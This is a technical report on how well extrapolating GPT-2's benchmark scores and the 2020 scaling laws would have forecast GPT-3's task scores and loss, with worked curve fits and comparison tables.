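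The stop-word filter behind GPT-2's 63.24% probably explains why the control's 63.6% is barely higher. Brown and colleagues mention that earlier work used such filters but never say they applied one. If they didn't, the like-for-like comparison is with GPT-2's unfiltered 52.66%, which the control beats by 11 points. The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model supports this reading, since its perplexity of 9.09 is close to GPT-2's 8.63 and its accuracy of 54.3% is close to GPT-2's unfiltered score. In that case, GPT-3's better predictions happened to raise accuracy about as much as the filter did for GPT-2, and the near-tie is a coincidence.

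The 350-million model also performs about as well as the 1.5-billion GPT-2 on the other English tasks. It scores 55.0 on CoQA against GPT-2's 55, 4.46% on Natural Questions against 4.1%, and 72.9% on Winograd schemas against 70.70%. The differences between the two families other than size therefore improved English results about as much as multiplying GPT-2's parameters by four would have. The full GPT-3 has 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but nearly 500 times as many as the 350-million model.

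Even a perfect forecast from GPT-2's CoQA curve in 2019, one that gave the exact score of a 175-billion-parameter model trained on WebText and tested in GPT-2's way, would probably have been below GPT-3's 81.5. Nobody trained such a model, so its score is unknown. Adding the GPT-3 family's gain between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's own score gives a crude estimate of about 71 on CoQA and 24% on Natural Questions.

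The estimate assumes that better text adds the same number of points at every model size, which may not be true. For example, a small model may lack the capacity to store what Wikipedia contains. Wikipedia would then help a large model more, and the estimate for Natural Questions would be too high. I would not trust the estimate for translation at all, because there is no reason to think that a huge model trained on 10 megabytes of French would improve at the same rate as one trained on plenty.

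### The missing summarisation score

The GPT-3 paper has no summarisation benchmark, although summarising news was one of the four tasks on the GPT-2 paper's opening chart. Later researchers tested GPT-3 on the same CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but much of that work used a different kind of model. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), for instance, tests text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That training included summarisation tasks but, as far as the researchers knew, not the standard news datasets. Because of this extra training, a good summary from that model can't be attributed to its size.

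*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) includes the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which did badly when people rated its summaries for faithfulness to the article, coherence and relevance. Without examples in the prompt, it often ignored the instruction and wrote something irrelevant. Instruct Ada, a much smaller model with instruction training, beat it on coherence and relevance. The study concludes that scale matters less than instruction training. Five examples in the prompt helped, and on faithfulness some models without instruction training then did as well as those that had it.

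This is some evidence that summarising ability doesn't rise smoothly with size alone, but it doesn't test GPT-2's trend. GPT-2 wasn't among the models described there, and a human rating can't be placed on a curve of ROUGE scores. The prompt was also an instruction, whereas GPT-2's was "TL;DR:", which may work better on a model trained only to predict web text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's instruction-trained models, uses the set-up closest to GPT-2's. It places "TL;DR:" after 2,354 of the news articles and scores the summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference. GPT-2's ROUGE-L was 26.58. Only a score for the original GPT-3, before training on human feedback, could extend GPT-2's curve, and only if the summaries were cut to length by the same rule. Since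 GPT-2 barely beat three random sentences from the article, small differences in procedure could hide the trend.

The trend may also not be worth extending. In the 2023 ratings, most of the automatic systems scored better than the reference summaries on all three qualities. ROUGE scores summaries by their resemblance to those references, so a model could lose points for writing better ones. The remaining candidates for a numerical test of the forecast are reading comprehension, translation and factual questions from the opening chart, along with LAMBADA and the Winograd schemas.

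## Fitting curves to the small models and extending them to 175 billion parameters

Radford and colleagues' curves stop at 1.5 billion parameters, so extending them to GPT-3 requires choosing a formula. There was little evidence to guide that choice. Of the task scores that the GPT-3 paper extends, only two had been published for more than one size of GPT-2 in February 2019: LAMBADA for all four sizes, and Natural Questions for the smallest and the largest. The fitted values below were calculated for this report from the published scores and appear in neither paper.

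### Three formulas

Write $x$ for $\log_{10} n$, where $n$ is the number of parameters in millions. A model ten times larger then has an $x$ one unit higher. GPT-2 is at 3.188 and GPT-3 at 5.243. With $S$ for the score in percent, three simple formulas are:

$$\text{straight line:}\quad S = a + bx$$

$$\text{logistic curve:}\quad \ln\frac{S}{100-S} = a + bx$$

$$\text{power law in the error rate:}\quad \log_{10}(100-S) = a - bx$$

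The straight line is the log-linear trend that the GPT-2 paper's abstract describes. Its defect is that it doesn't stop at 100.

On a logistic curve, every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by the same factor. The score follows an S shape, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. That is plausible for a test with a few easy items, a few very hard ones and most in between. The curve also stays between 0% and 100%.

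If the error rate follows a power law in model size, every tenfold increase in size cuts it by the same proportion. For example, if a model gets 40% of answers wrong and one ten times larger gets 30% wrong, the next tenfold increase brings the error rate to 22.5%. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss falls as a smooth power law as models grow. The error rate is a different quantity, but it might behave similarly.

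Each formula has two unknown numbers, $a$ and $b$. Least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the data. For the logistic curve and the error law, these are differences in the transformed quantity on the left-hand side of the formula.

### LAMBADA from GPT-2's four scores

| Parameters (millions) | $x$ | Accuracy $S$ (%) | $\ln\frac{S}{100-S}$ | $\log_{10}(100-S)$ |
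|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 2.068 | 45.99 | −0.161 | 1.732 |
| 345 | 2.538 | 55.48 | 0.220 | 1.649 |
| 762 | 2.882 | 60.12 | 0.410 | 1.601 |
| 1,542 | 3.188 | 63.24 | 0.543 | 1.565 |
| Average | 2.669 | 56.21 | 0.253 | 1.637 |

For the straight line, the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(S-\bar{S})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2} = \frac{10.72}{0.693} \approx 15.47$$

points per tenfold increase, where the bars mark averages. The fitted line passes through the point where $x$ and $S$ both have their average values. GPT-3's $x$ is 2.574 above the average, so the forecast is $56.21 + 15.47 \times 2.574 \approx 96.0\%$.

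The same calculation on the fourth column gives a logistic slope of 0.630. At GPT-3's size the transformed score is $0.253 + 0.630 \times 2.574 \approx 1.875$, which converts back to $100/(1+e^{-1.875}) \approx 86.7\%$. The last column gives a slope of −0.1498, so each tenfold increase in size removes about 29% of the mistakes. The transformed error at GPT-3's size is $1.637 - 0.1498 \times 2.574 \approx 1.251$, or an error rate of 17.8% and an accuracy of 82.2%.

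The straight line overestimates GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy of 76.2% by 20 points, the logistic curve by 10 and the error law by 6. The logistic forecast is within half a point of GPT-3's few-shot score of 86.4%, but this is a coincidence, since the four GPT-2 scores come from prompts without worked examples.

The true gap is probably smaller than it appears. GPT-2's 63.24% includes the stop-word filter, and GPT-3's 76.2% apparently doesn't. At 1.5 billion parameters, the filter corrected 22% of GPT-2's mistakes. If it corrected the same share of GPT-3's, the zero-shot score would be about 81.5%, less than a point from the error law's forecast. Nobody has reported that measurement, and the filter might well help less with a model that already makes fewer of the mistakes it corrects.

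The straight line comes within 1.3 points of every GPT-2 score, the logistic curve within 1.2 and the error law within 0.8. LAMBADA has 5,153 passages, so chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points. The error law fits slightly better, so a forecaster in 2019 could have preferred it, but the three formulas are nearly indistinguishable over the measured range, and they are 14 points apart at GPT-3's size.

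Choosing the formula that fits best isn't safe either. A parabola, $S = a + bx + cx^2$, has one more adjustable constant than the others and fits far more closely, passing within 0.15 points of all four scores. But it peaks at about 65% near 5 billion parameters, then falls to 49% at 175 billion. GPT-2's gains per tenfold increase had halved over the measured range, and the parabola extends that slowdown until the gains become losses. Few people would believe this forecast, but they would be rejecting it because of a general belief about large models, since the parabola fits the four scores best.

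### How the trend looked in February 2020

Before GPT-3, forecasters could check the curves against two models larger than GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* reports 66.51% on LAMBADA for NVIDIA's model of 8.3 billion parameters. Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, scored 68.0%.

| Formula fitted to GPT-2 | Forecast at 8.3 billion (%) | Forecast at 17 billion (%) | Forecast at 175 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 75.5 | 80.4 | 96.0 |
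| Logistic curve | 73.9 | 77.5 | 86.7 |
| Power law in the error rate | 71.8 | 74.7 | 82.2 |
| Measured | 66.5 | 68.0 | 76.2 |

Every forecast was too high at both sizes, and the errors were growing. The straight line was 9 points too high at 8.3 billion parameters and 12 points too high at 17 billion. GPT-2 had held the record with 63.24%, and a model eleven times larger improved on that by less than 5 points. Someone who had trusted a log-linear trend in 2019 had good reason to drop it, and that spring some researchers published arguments that the gains from scaling were running out.

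Part of the shortfall came from the way the companies tested their models. Microsoft noted in a footnote to its results that OpenAI had used stop-word filtering but NVIDIA and Microsoft had not. Without the filter GPT-2 scored 52.66%, so the comparable gain from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG is 15.3 points, or 14.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters. That nearly matches the slope of the straight line through GPT-2's own four scores, whereas using the filtered score gives a slope of 4.6. NVIDIA's smallest model, with 355 million parameters, scored 45.18%, while OpenAI's 345M model scored 55.48%, a gap of about ten points, which is roughly what the filter adds.

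The size of the model was not the only thing that had changed, though. NVIDIA trained on 174 gigabytes of text, including Wikipedia and news articles, where GPT-2 had 40 gigabytes. The cleaner test is to leave GPT-2 out. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG on the same type of data as NVIDIA's models and copied their training settings to make the results comparable, so the four models form a series of their own:

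| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA, no filter (%) | Points gained per tenfold increase since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, small | 355 million | 45.18 | |
| Megatron-LM, medium | 2.5 billion | 61.73 | 19.5 |
| Megatron-LM, large | 8.3 billion | 66.51 | 9.2 |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 68.0 | 4.8 |

Here the rate of gain halves at each step, and no filter explains the slowdown. Continuing at 4.8 points per tenfold increase from Turing-NLG gives 72.8% at 175 billion parameters, and continuing to halve the rate gives less. GPT-3 scored 76.2%, so both forecasts were too low, although the slowdown in these models was real.

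Fitting the three formulas to this series gives forecasts for GPT-3 of 84.2% with the straight line, 80.5% with the logistic curve and 77.9% with the error law. Someone in February 2020 who had only published numbers but chose the error law could therefore have forecast GPT-3's zero-shot LAMBADA score to within two points. The series covers a factor of 48 in size and GPT-3 is only a factor of 10 beyond it, so extrapolating from this series is much easier than extrapolating from the GPT-2 models.

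Turing-NLG's size wasn't the only thing limiting its score. The GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters scored 70.3% and 72.5% zero-shot, both higher than Turing-NLG, which has more parameters. The difference may come from training. NVIDIA and Microsoft trained their models for 300,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 157 billion tokens, and NVIDIA's models went through their text more than four times. Brown and colleagues trained every model on 300 billion tokens from a much larger collection. A large model probably gains less from its size when it trains repeatedly on the same text.

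The sceptics were still partly right about zero-shot LAMBADA, where gains slowed at the largest scale. The GPT-3 family gained 8.9 points from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters but only 3.7 points from 13 to 175 billion, or 3.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

### Natural Questions from two scores

On Natural Questions, the two GPT-2 scores are about 0.77% for the smallest model and 4.1% for the largest, and the GPT-3 score to predict is 29.9%, measured few-shot. Every formula with two adjustable constants fits two scores exactly, so fitting errors can't be used to choose between formulas.

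| Formula | Forecast at 175 billion (%) |
|---|---|
| Power law in the error rate | 9.9 |
| Straight line | 10.2 |
| Logistic curve | 49.3 |
| Power law in the score | 87.5 |

The last formula, which is new, assumes that each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the score itself by a constant. From the smallest to the largest GPT-2, $x$ rises by 1.120, so the straight line climbs $3.33/1.120 \approx 2.97$ points per unit. GPT-3 is another 2.055 units on, which adds 6.1 points to 4.1%. Under the power law in the score, the rise of 1.120 multiplies the score by 5.3, so the 2.055 units to GPT-3 multiply it by $5.3^{2.055/1.120} \approx 21.3$, taking it from 4.1% to 87.5%.

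The forecasts differ by a factor of nine because the rise from 0.77% to 4.1% can be treated as a gain of about 3 points or as a fivefold increase. The straight line continues the gain in points, while the power law in the score continues the multiplication. A logistic curve nearly matches that power law while the score is low, since $100 - S$ hardly changes, and falls well below it only as the score approaches 50%. The error law stays close to the straight line, because going from 99.2% wrong to 95.9% wrong removes only 3% of the mistakes. On LAMBADA, where scores were already near the middle of the scale, the forecasts disagreed less.

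Low scores are also noisy relative to their size. If the test had about as many questions as GPT-3's 3,610, the smallest model got 28 right, and chance could easily have made that 23 or 33. With 33, the power law fitted to the score gives 64% for GPT-3, and with 23 it gives 125%, which is impossible. The logistic forecast ranges from 42% to 58%. The straight-line forecast stays within half a point of 10%, but GPT-3 scored three times that.

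The 29.9% result lies between the straight line and the logistic curve, but a forecaster could not have worked out where from the two GPT-2 scores. A cautious reader in 2019 would have had to predict a range of 10% to 90%.

For CoQA, the only exact score available is the largest model's 55 F1, so the smallest model's score has to be read off the chart. A straight line through the two scores reaches GPT-3's zero-shot 81.5 if the smallest model scored about 41, and nearly 93 if it scored 34.5, as the smallest model in the GPT-3 family did. Misreading the smallest model's score by one point shifts the forecast by 1.8 points, so a three-point error, which is easy to make on a small figure, shifts it by more than five.

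### The same fits within the GPT-3 family

GPT-2's scores could be poor guides to GPT-3's because the formulas are wrong, or because OpenAI changed the training text and prompts between the two papers. All eight GPT-3 models share their training text and prompts, so fitting the formulas to the four smallest and comparing the predictions with the largest model's scores tests the formulas without those changes. The four smallest span a factor of 10 in parameter count, about as much as GPT-2's four sizes, and the largest model has 135 times as many parameters as the biggest of the four.

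The scores for the fit, with GPT-3's in the last column, are:

| Task and prompt | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, few-shot (%) | 1.72 | 4.46 | 7.89 | 9.72 | 29.9 |
| CoQA, zero-shot (F1) | 34.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 4.98 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot (%) | 42.7 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
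| Winograd schemas, zero-shot (%) | 66.3 | 72.9 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 88.3 |

Least squares gives these forecasts:

| Task and prompt | Straight line | Logistic curve | Power law in the error rate | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, few-shot | 26.7 | 85.3 | 24.5 | 29.9 |
| CoQA, zero-shot | 132.4 | 96.8 | 91.1 | 81.5 |
| French to English, few-shot | 87.6 | 98.1 | 65.5 | 39.2 |
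| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 108.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 76.2 |
| Winograd schemas, zero-shot | 98.9 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |

The forecasts were unreliable even with the text and prompts held fixed. Two of the straight-line forecasts exceed 100. The error law comes closest on four of the five tasks, but it is 10 points too high on CoQA and LAMBADA and 26 too high on translation. Outside Natural Questions, every forecast in the table is too high.

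Natural Questions is the only task that "log-linear" described well. At 135 times the largest fitted size, the straight line is about 3 points too low, and the score rises by roughly 8 to 14 points per tenfold increase in size at every later step. The logistic curve, which looked like a reasonable compromise on the GPT-2 scores, is 55 points too high, and a power law in the score predicts a score of 438%.

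This also explains why GPT-2's own straight line fell so far short on Natural Questions. Its shape was about right, but its slope was too small. GPT-2 gained 3.0 points per tenfold increase in parameters, while the four small GPT-3 models gained 3.5 with no examples in the prompt, 4.3 with one, and 8.0 with 64. Even with the right kind of curve, a forecaster working from GPT-2's scores would have needed to know that the next team would put 64 examples in the prompt.

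The smallest model inflates the translation forecasts. It has 125 million parameters and scores 5 BLEU, while the 350-million-parameter model scores 25.5, about 20 points more. GPT-3 is 500 times larger than that second model but scores less than 14 points higher. The smallest model most likely can barely do the task even with examples, so its score belongs to a different part of the curve. A forecaster might reasonably drop it and fit the other three. The forecasts then fall to 51.8 for the straight line, 55.7 for the logistic curve and 48.3 for the error law, which are closer but still at least 9 points too high.

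The CoQA forecast also depends on the assumed maximum score. People score about 89 F1, but all three formulas either treat 100 as the maximum or set no maximum. Applying the error law to the distance from 89 instead of 100 lowers the forecast from 91.1 to 85.0. This correction was possible in 2019 because the CoQA paper had already reported human performance. BLEU has no equally clear human maximum, and a translation researcher would have considered GPT-3's 39.2 a strong result even though it is far below 100.

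On Winograd schemas, the error law's prediction is off by one point and the logistic curve's by less than three. Scores on this task start at 66%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and rise slowly, so large errors were less likely.

### Span and reach

The reliability of an extrapolation depends on how much the fitted models differ in size (the span) and how much larger the target is (the reach). For the LAMBADA line, fitted by least squares, an independent error of one point in each of the four GPT-2 scores produces a standard error of 1.9 points at 17 billion parameters and 3.1 at 175 billion. LAMBADA's sampling error is 0.7 points, so the standard error at GPT-3's size is about 2 points. The formulas disagree by 14 points, and more test items can't reduce that disagreement, so measuring the four small models more carefully would have helped very little.

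More sizes can. Adding the GPT-3 family's models of 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters to the four smallest widens the span to a factor of 104 and shortens the reach to 13. The table shows what that does to the error law's forecasts:

| Task and prompt | Fitted to four models | Fitted to seven models | GPT-3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, few-shot | 24.5 | 29.0 | 29.9 |
| CoQA, zero-shot | 91.1 | 86.9 | 81.5 |
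| French to English, few-shot | 65.5 | 50.3 | 39.2 |
| LAMBADA, zero-shot | 86.2 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Winograd schemas, zero-shot | 89.3 | 93.0 | 88.3 |

The average error falls from 10.5 points to 5.6. The forecast for Natural Questions is within a point of the actual score. The forecast for Winograd schemas gets worse because the score barely rose between 13 and 175 billion parameters (from 87.9% to 88.3%, a difference of one question). The near-perfect forecast from four models was therefore partly luck.

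The scores of GPT-2's four sizes could therefore mainly predict whether a model 113 times larger would do better or worse. Every straight line, logistic curve and error law fitted to GPT-2's scores and to the four small GPT-3 models predicted higher scores, and GPT-3 did score higher on all of these tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of these three formulas can rise and then level off below 100, and the parabola, which can turn, got the direction wrong on LAMBADA. The four sizes also gave a usable estimate of the next few points of improvement. At 8.3 billion parameters, five times GPT-2's size, the error law's prediction for LAMBADA was 5 points too high, partly because of the filter.

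The small models' results were not enough to determine the shape of the curve beyond the measured range, its upper limit, or whether the smallest model followed the same trend as the rest. Even with seven models, the translation forecast is 11 points too high, because the score jumps between 125 and 350 million parameters and then climbs slowly, and none of the three formulas fits both the jump and the slow climb.

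## Forecasting the training loss first

A forecaster who distrusted the task scores in early 2020 could have started by estimating the loss, which measures how well a 175-billion-parameter model would predict text. The loss is easier to extrapolate than a test score because it doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt and can be averaged over hundreds of millions of tokens, whereas LAMBADA has only 5,153 passages. The forecaster would then have had the harder task of working out what a model with that loss could do.

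*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the formulas for the first step. OpenAI published it on 23 January 2020, four months before GPT-3, so it was early enough to be an advance forecast, if a formula for the loss counts as a forecast.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers, the same type of neural network as GPT-2 and GPT-3, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They used WebText2, which adds ten months of newer Reddit links to GPT-2's WebText and contains about 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on 660 million tokens kept out of training. Their parameter counts exclude embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trend in loss was much cleaner without them. Embeddings make up about 5% of GPT-2's parameters and less than 1% of GPT-3's.

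"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured how the loss depended on model size, data and compute. To see the effect of size, the researchers trained models of many sizes on all the text until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained one model, with the same layers and width as the 762M GPT-2, on smaller and smaller portions of the text. For compute, they looked at all the models at every stage of training and recorded the lowest loss any had reached for a given amount of calculation. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like the largest GPT-2, with 48 narrower layers.

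In each case the loss followed a power law,

$$L = \left(\frac{K}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of compute, and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants from the fit.

| What limits the model | $K$ | $\alpha$ | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $8.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens | $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.095 | 20% lower |
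| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | $3.1 \times 10^{8}$ | 0.050 | 11% lower |

Each law holds when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance. The compute law also assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for the budget. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that someone with ten times as much compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. GPT-3's design followed from this analysis, which Brown and colleagues cite as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual.

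### From 1.5 to 175 billion parameters

The size law gives these losses for GPT-2 and GPT-3:

$$\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{1.5\times10^{9}}\right)^{0.076} \approx 2.30 \qquad \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{1.75\times10^{11}}\right)^{0.076} \approx 1.60$$

The loss falls by 30%, and the perplexity halves, from about 10 to about 5.

This calculation assumes that GPT-3 trains until it stops improving, on as much text as it can use. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model of $N$ parameters needs about $5{,}000 \times N^{0.74}$ tokens to avoid overfitting (learning quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text). At GPT-3's size, that is roughly a trillion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, so the forecast of 1.60 is too optimistic.

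The compute law suits an unfinished training run better. Kaplan and colleagues estimate compute as six operations per parameter per token, which for GPT-3 is $6 \times 1.75\times10^{11} \times 3\times10^{11} \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The law then gives

$$\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{3{,}650}\right)^{0.050} \approx 1.76$$

A forecaster would have had to know the length of the training run as well as the number of parameters to get this figure.

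Both calculations also assume that the next model learns from similar text, cut into tokens in the same way, and that the power law continues. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the law bending, but they knew it eventually had to, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. They also estimated where it would bend. If compute grows as they recommend, the amount of text grows slowly, and the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. This happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, although the compute and parameter figures could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten. GPT-3's compute is within a factor of three of that point, so someone applying the formula to GPT-3 in January 2020 would have been extrapolating close to where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

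They also had no theory of why the laws hold, and conceded that this made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Researchers are still working on a theory. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for example, splits the loss into the improvement from each additional token of context.

### How close the loss forecast came

Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for their eight models and six extra-small ones, which had as few as 100,000 parameters. They extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude and saw "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

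The GPT-3 paper shows this on a chart, and a later OpenAI paper gives numbers. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) refitted the laws to the GPT-3 family's results. The exponent for compute changed from 0.050 to 0.048 and the one for parameters from 0.076 to 0.070. At GPT-3's compute, the new curve gives a loss of 1.73, against 1.76 from the old one. The gap is about 2%, roughly what Henighan and colleagues would expect from the change of training text and the doubling of context length alone. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because 1.73 is a point on a fitted curve rather than GPT-3's measured loss, and GPT-3's results helped to determine that curve. It is still far closer than any of the task-score forecasts at the same distance.

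The forecast did worse on unfamiliar text. On Penn Treebank, GPT-2's perplexity was 35.8 and GPT-3's was 20.5. These correspond to losses of 3.58 and 3.02, a fall of 16%. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, falls with model size at nearly the same rate as on WebText2. If the loss on Penn Treebank had fallen by the forecast 30%, GPT-3's perplexity would have been about 12. Using the compute law's loss of 1.76 for GPT-3 instead gives about 15, still well below the actual 20.5.

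One likely reason is that a model's loss is higher on text unlike its training data. Kaplan and colleagues described this difference as a roughly constant amount added to the loss. If that amount doesn't shrink as the model grows, the same reduction in loss is a smaller percentage of the total. Whatever the reason, the power law was accurate for text resembling the training data but only a rough guide for a particular old benchmark.

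### From the loss to a task score

Brown and colleagues were careful about the second step. They observed that the loss correlates well with performance on many tasks and seemed to improve smoothly with scale. They inferred that "it is plausible that in-context learning abilities might show similarly strong gains", and presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues had been even more cautious. They said someone needed to investigate whether a lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks, and warned that smooth improvements in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to the economy, where steady growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

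LAMBADA is a good test of forecasting loss from model size and then accuracy from loss, because the GPT-2 paper lists both perplexity and accuracy at all four sizes. Accuracy rises almost linearly as the loss on the test falls, by about 12 points for each unit of loss. A power law in the number of parameters, fitted to the four GPT-2 losses, predicts a LAMBADA perplexity of 2.3 at 175 billion parameters, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79% on the linear fit. GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy was 76.2%, with a perplexity of 3.00. Forecasts of accuracy directly from size, using the same four models, ranged from 82% to 96%.

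With GPT-3's actual perplexity, the line from GPT-2 gives an even better forecast, 75.9%, but this is partly luck. The stop-word filter apparently raised only GPT-2's accuracies, so the smaller GPT-3 models fall well below the line, by 11 points at 125 million parameters and 5 at 1.3 billion. The gap happens to close at 175 billion. LAMBADA accuracy is also unusually easy to forecast from perplexity, since both score the same prediction.

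For most tasks, the connection between training loss and score is looser. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 has a single training loss, yet its score on Natural Questions doubles when the prompt contains 64 examples, so the training loss alone cannot predict both scores. With that same loss, GPT-3 passed some tests but did little better than chance, even with examples, at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and on a difficult test of whether one sentence implies another.

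### What a perplexity figure leaves open

People were still arguing over whether the loss was the right thing to forecast long after GPT-3 appeared. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, about whether AI will advance gradually or suddenly, recounts an exchange in which Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank. He measured the trend over calendar time rather than model size, so GPT-3 could fit it and still miss the forecast from the scaling laws.

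Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. He said the continuing trend was itself news, because many people had expected scaling to stop working. More basically, he objected that nothing about a loss of 0.80 bits per character on Penn Treebank shows that a model will be useful while one at 0.90 is largely useless. He said researchers at OpenAI may have had faith in scaling, but they could not have told anyone in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters and become much more interesting at around 100 billion.

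Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects sudden change, took the objection further. He argued that no one could have used the smooth line to predict when abilities would appear unless they had already watched the same thing happen elsewhere and knew which loss went with which ability. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual change, answered that he was happy to make predictions about benchmarks, revenue or jobs too. If those were also the wrong measures, he said, his opponents should propose something else that people could measure.

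Henighan and colleagues found evidence for Christiano's side outside language. They trained models of different sizes on mathematics problems and found that models with the same training loss did almost equally well at each level of difficulty, whatever their size. In that setting, the loss was nearly enough to predict the score. The language results point the same way on average. Brown and colleagues had worried that the lower loss might come from learning irrelevant details of the training text, but found that scores improved consistently across a wide range of tasks.

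The same paper also shows a limit to this approach, because the loss alone can understate how much larger models improve. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict images pixel by pixel, then fine-tuned them to recognise what the images showed. Recognition errors kept falling as a power law of model size even where the pixel loss was close to its lowest possible value.

Researchers can measure the link between loss and task performance, but it takes extra work. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) fits one law that predicts the loss and a second that predicts the average error on 17 tests from the loss. Training the models took about 100 hours for the first law and about 1,000 for the second, on the same type of graphics processor. Because the second law predicts an average, surprises on individual tests can cancel out.

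In January 2020, nobody had a law for predicting GPT-3's task scores from its loss. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas estimated the loss well, and better than any of the fits to task scores estimated accuracy. The LAMBADA results suggest that using the loss could have improved some of those accuracy forecasts too. But the formulas have no term for the number of examples in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues' most important claim was about the effect of those examples. To connect a loss of 1.7 to a few-shot score on Natural Questions, a forecaster would have needed results from smaller models prompted in the same way, and the GPT-2 paper contains only two.

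## What the GPT-2 results could not show

Both Natural Questions scores in the GPT-2 paper come from prompts with examples, and the paper has no scores without them for comparison. Radford and colleagues included examples in some prompts and not in others, but they never reported the same task both ways or varied the number of examples. A forecaster therefore had no trend in the effect of examples to extend.

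### How much the examples help

Brown and colleagues ran nearly every task both ways at all eight sizes. Subtracting each zero-shot score from the few-shot score gives the gain from examples, in points:

| Task | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −13.9 | 2.8 | −6.6 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| CoQA | −3.4 | −3.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
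| Natural Questions | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| SAT analogies | −5.1 | 1.4 | −2.4 | −3.5 | −1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Removing symbols | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 26.4 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions. The SAT analogies are 374 word-pair questions from the American college entrance exam. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best ending to a story or a set of instructions. In the symbol task, the model has to restore a word that has a stray character between every two letters.

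On LAMBADA, adding examples to the prompt lowers the 125M model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raises GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. The 22.0% may be an error in the paper's appendix, which lists the same accuracy and perplexity for that model with one example as with fifteen. But the 350M model loses 14 points too, and its entries look normal. The few-shot prompts also mark the missing word with a blank, so the changes aren't due only to the examples.

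Giving GPT-3 one fill-in-the-blank example lowers its accuracy on LAMBADA at every model size, including 175 billion parameters (72.5%, against 76.2% with no examples). Brown and colleagues suggest that all the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. Someone who had tested GPT-2 with only one example would probably have concluded that examples lower accuracy.

The other rows don't follow a common curve either. On the SAT analogies, examples make little consistent difference up to 13 billion parameters, then add 11.5 points at 175 billion. On TriviaQA, the gain from examples falls by more than half from 13 billion to 175 billion, because the zero-shot score jumps from 41.8% to 64.3%. On HellaSwag, examples hardly change the score at any size.

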